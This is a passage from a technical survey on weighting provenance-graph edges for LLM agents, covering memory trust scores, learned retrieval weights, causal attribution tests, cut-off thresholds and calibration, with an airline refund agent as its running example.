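Recorded edges can also carry weights unrelated to influence. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far an agent should trust a memory from its recorded history. It multiplies factors for the trustworthiness of the memory's sources, any warnings attached to them, the number and type of rewrites, and the reliability of the agent that wrote the memory. A summary with factors of 0.9 for its source, 0.87 for the rewriting and 0.95 for its writer has a trust value of 0.74. If one of its ancestors is marked as untrusted, a further factor of 0.25 lowers this to 0.19.

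The system compares the result with a threshold that rises with the risk of the proposed action: 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for most other actions and 0.85 for high-risk ones. The summary with a value of 0.74 could support an ordinary booking change but not a high-risk payment. The 0.85 here is a minimum level of trust, whereas in Tokengeist it is a fraction of the strongest edge's attribution score. The two kinds of weight can also differ completely, because an untrusted document lowers a summary's trust value whenever it is among the inputs, even if the summary used nothing from it.

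Wang and colleagues ran MAP-Graph on 2,700 synthetic tasks with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its success rate was 94.96%, but this counts any cautious response as a success when the action should not have gone ahead. It chose exactly the right response in 72.70% of tasks. Without the trust calculation, that rate fell to 56.44%, and the share of unsafe actions rose from 1.52% to 8.56%. These figures come from a single run, and the benchmark supplied the origins and trust labels that a real system would have to obtain.

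Giving each edge a type prevents its weight from standing for several relations at once. The survey of agent provenance by Wang and colleagues defines nine relations and separates those about evidence from those about causes or the order of execution. When content flowed from a source to a claim but the record doesn't show whether the source supports or undermines the claim, the survey's evidence view shows a *candidate* link, which indicates a possible contribution. An attribution score can help someone decide which candidate links to examine, but even a high score doesn't show that the source supports the claim.

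### Weights learned from reports and retrieval logs

Another type of weight is updated as an agent uses its memory. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (Farhat, Desmond and Kyrillidis, 2026) describes GraphMemory, which stores lessons from earlier problems and connects those that may be useful together. The agent reports which moves it made between lessons, and after each answer a model labels those moves helpful, harmful or neutral. Helpful and harmful labels update the weight of that move's edge, and later searches follow higher-weight edges first.

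The weight is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way to estimate a proportion from counts. With a uniform starting assumption and equally confident labels, $h$ helpful and $m$ harmful labels give

$$\frac{h+1}{h+m+2}.$$

A weight of 0.75 can come from eight helpful labels and two harmful ones, or from two helpful labels and no harmful ones. The weight alone doesn't show how many labels it is based on, so the counts are worth storing too.

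On two financial reasoning tasks, GraphMemory used 81% to 85% fewer tokens to build its memory than ACE, a system that puts its whole memory into every prompt. Its accuracy ranged from 4.0 percentage points below ACE's to 1.5 points above. These results suggest the weights are good enough to guide retrieval, but accuracy and token counts don't show whether the agent really used the lessons it reported using. An edge weight of 0.75 means that two lessons seemed useful together, not that one was derived from the other, so it would be a mistake to use it to decide which lessons to withdraw after an error.

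A system could instead learn each memory's value from a log of which memories it retrieved and whether it succeeded. In *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, Behnam (2026) proves that this fails if the system always retrieves the same number of memories. Consider an agent that retrieves two of its four memories for each question and succeeds half the time, whichever pair it retrieves. Its success rate without memories might be 0.1, with each memory adding 0.2, or it might be 0.5, with the memories adding nothing. The success rate for every pair is 0.5 in both cases, so logging more questions couldn't distinguish them. Retrieving a single memory could, because the success rate would then be 0.3 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

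Behnam examined 55 configurations of 14 standard memory benchmarks and found none in which the log determined the value of even one memory. A standard regression would still return a number for every memory. When the system always retrieves certain memories together, the log can determine at most their joint value. If the refund agent always retrieved documents A and B together, no statistical method could work out from the log how much each contributed.

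Varying the number of memories and sometimes adding relevant ones that the system has rarely retrieved makes the log more informative. On a pooled version of HotpotQA, this raised the share of memories whose value could be determined from 0.1% to 79.7%, while accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points. On LoCoMo, accuracy rose by 2.7 points. A developer who has stored the full input can also rerun an old question without one of its memories to get a comparison that the log lacks.

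### What each kind of evidence can justify

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes an order of evidence for investigating harm caused by groups of agents. No one has built the design yet, so its value here is in the rules it proposes. Investigators start with text similarity, then use attention or attribution scores if they have access to the model's internals. They use both only to select candidates for testing, and they need a removal test to claim that something caused the outcome. They must record an agent's explanation of its own behaviour as a document with no causal edges.

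This last rule conflicts with GraphMemory's use of reported transitions, but the two systems serve different purposes. A wrong report in GraphMemory might make the next retrieved lesson less useful, while a wrong report in an investigation could misplace blame. HANSARD's rule is consistent with the earlier evidence that commercial models' reports often omit what influenced them.

Sardianos and colleagues also require investigators to run a removal test several times, report a 95% interval for the effect and state in advance how large an effect has to be to count. They let investigators who find no cause say only that none appeared among the combinations tested, because redundant causes can hide one another. Investigators should make no causal claim if the model provider has changed the model without notice and the original run can't be reproduced.

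To detect redundant or combined causes, Sardianos and colleagues compare the effect of removing all the agents with the sum of the effects of removing each one:

$$\rho = \frac{v(\text{all}) - \sum_i v(i)}{v(\text{all})}.$$

Here $v$ is the reduction in the probability of harm. A value of $\rho$ near 1 means that the group was decisive but no single agent was. The formula also works for the log-probability of the refund promise. Removing both policy documents lowers the log-probability by 6, while removing either one alone has no effect, so $\rho$ is 1 for this pair, which means the documents are redundant.

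When computed over all four items together, however, $\rho$ is 0. Removing all four lowers the log-probability by 6, and the individual effects also add up to 6 because removing the booking date C is enough to eliminate the promise. With this necessary item in the group, $\rho$ doesn't show that the other pair is redundant. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that no one has studied how the measure behaves when only some causes are redundant. The measure is therefore safer to apply to small groups of similar items than to a whole context.

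### Where a cut-off falls

A system that stores weights will eventually have to make decisions based on them, usually by ignoring edges whose weights fall below a threshold. The table shows the refund example under a rule like Tokengeist's, which keeps edges that score at least 0.85 times the highest score. The percentages are each item's share of the total score.

| Item | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value | Surrogate weight |
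|---|---|---|---|
| A (refund policy) | 0 (0%) | 1 (17%) | 1.5 (20%) |
| B (refund policy) | 0 (0%) | 1 (17%) | 1.5 (20%) |
| C (booking date) | 6 (100%) | 4 (67%) | 4.5 (60%) |
| D (baggage notice) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Score needed to stay | 5.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

All three methods keep only C. Someone reading this graph would conclude that the promise came from the booking date, but the agent would not have made it without at least one of A and B. Comparing the methods would not reveal the error, because the same cut-off removes the policy from all three graphs.

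If the cut-off is based on shares, the result depends on the attribution method. A and B pass an 18% cut-off under the surrogate, but not under the other two methods. At 15%, they also pass under the Shapley values. Under leave-one-out scores, they fail any cut-off above zero.

Lowering the cut-off helps only when the context contains few copies of the policy. With five copies, each has only 3% of the total Shapley value, so even a 15% cut-off would drop them all. Treating the copies as one item gives the policy the same score as the booking date, so both edges stay.

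A relative cut-off has the opposite weakness, because it always keeps at least one edge, even if removing the whole context would barely change the answer. For example, if an agent answers from knowledge stored in the model's weights and the three highest scores are 0.020, 0.018 and 0.001, the 0.85 rule keeps the first two. Requiring a minimum score prevents this when scores are measured as changes in log-probability. Attention scores have no fixed scale, so they need calibration before a minimum is meaningful.

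A sufficiency test on the kept items would show that C alone isn't enough to support the promise, but A and C together are. That set still omits B, which may be acceptable to a reader who wants to check the promise but not to a publisher who expects payment for B.

### The cost of a wrong edge

The right cut-off depends on what happens when the graph omits a real dependency or includes a false one.

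| Use | Cost of a missing edge | Cost of a false edge |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing work after an error | A false conclusion stays in use and can spread | Someone rechecks or discards sound work |
| Choosing what to review first | The reviewer finds the cause late or not at all | The reviewer reads an irrelevant item |
| Dropping text from a context | The agent loses information it needs | The context stays longer than necessary |
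| Giving credit | A contributor gets nothing | Someone else takes part of the payment |

Let $p$ be the probability that the output really depends on an item. Keeping the edge is worthwhile if the expected cost of omitting it is greater than the expected cost of including it, which means

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}} + c_{\text{missing}}}.$$

In the airline's case, leaving a wrong refund promise in place might cost €300, while rechecking a sound one costs €3. The edge is worth following if $p$ is above about 1%. The threshold rises if the system deletes work without rechecking it, because a false edge then costs much more. It is therefore cheaper to use weak edges to choose what to recheck, and to delete only what fails the check.

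For review, missing the cause might add an hour of work, and reading an irrelevant item might take ten minutes. This gives a threshold of 14%. A ranking can work better than a cut-off because the reviewer can start at the top and stop once they find the cause. Small errors in the scores then matter little unless they push the cause far down the list.

Credit is different because one publisher's gain is another's loss. If overpaying and underpaying are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. But payment depends on how much each source contributed, not only whether it did, so even a perfect list of edges wouldn't determine the amounts. Those depend on what counts as fair, which we can't settle by measuring influence more accurately.

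### From a score to a probability

The inequality uses a probability, but attribution scores aren't probabilities. An attention score of 0.05 might indicate a dependency 70% of the time in one system and 10% in another. One can estimate the probability for each range of scores by sampling edges with low, medium and high scores, removing the corresponding items and counting how often the output changes materially. Here is an invented result for 200 edges.

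| Attention score | Edges tested | Removals that changed the output | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.02 to 0.05 | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Above 0.05 | 50 | 35 | 70% |

Given the costs above, the airline should follow all these edges when looking for work to recheck, because even the lowest band is above 1%. A reviewer could skip the lowest band. Only the highest band would pass the 50% threshold for credit.

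The low-scoring edges need the largest sample because they are the ones a system is likely to discard. If three of 100 removals change the output, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8.5%. If none do, the rate could still be 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of these edges matter would take about 300 removals, none of which change the output. The samples should also come from many conversations, since edges from the same conversation tend to be similar.

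The removals must match how the scores will be used. If the scores will be used to find which work an error has affected, the agent must redo the later steps after each removal, because rescoring a fixed reply captures only direct effects. The sample must include removals of groups of items as well as single items, so that duplicates such as A and B don't count as irrelevant.

### A procedure for storing and using weights

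A developer can combine recorded edges, attribution scores and removal tests as follows:

1. Keep every edge that the software can record directly, such as the link from a tool call to its result or from a saved memory to the step that wrote it. Label each edge with its type, and don't let a low attribution score delete it.
2. Store estimated scores on separate edges. Beside each score, store the attribution method, the model and its version, the target span and the measure. If a small open model scored the output of a commercial one, record both models.
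3. Keep low-scoring edges, or at least the complete input from which someone could calculate them again. Apply a cut-off only when using the graph, because recheck, review and credit need different ones. Storage is rarely an obstacle, since a 30-turn conversation has only a few hundred possible links between turns.
4. Calibrate the scores on sampled removals, and repeat this whenever the agent's model, the scoring model or the attribution method changes. Keep scores from different methods separate unless each has its own calibration.
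5. Group items that may replace one another, such as copies of a document, several memories made from one source, or a tool result and the reply that repeats it. Test each group by removing all of its members together. Text similarity is useful here because it can find likely copies without having to show influence.
6. Before an irreversible decision, rerun the step with and without the suspect item or group, several times each. If the airline plans to delete a customer record because it seems to have caused a false promise, it should first check that the promise disappears without the record. If the original model is no longer available, it should treat the edge as a candidate and keep a copy of the record.

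After only a few reruns, it may be unclear whether a difference is due to chance. The airline can then run more tests, or it can stop the agent from using the record but keep the record as evidence.
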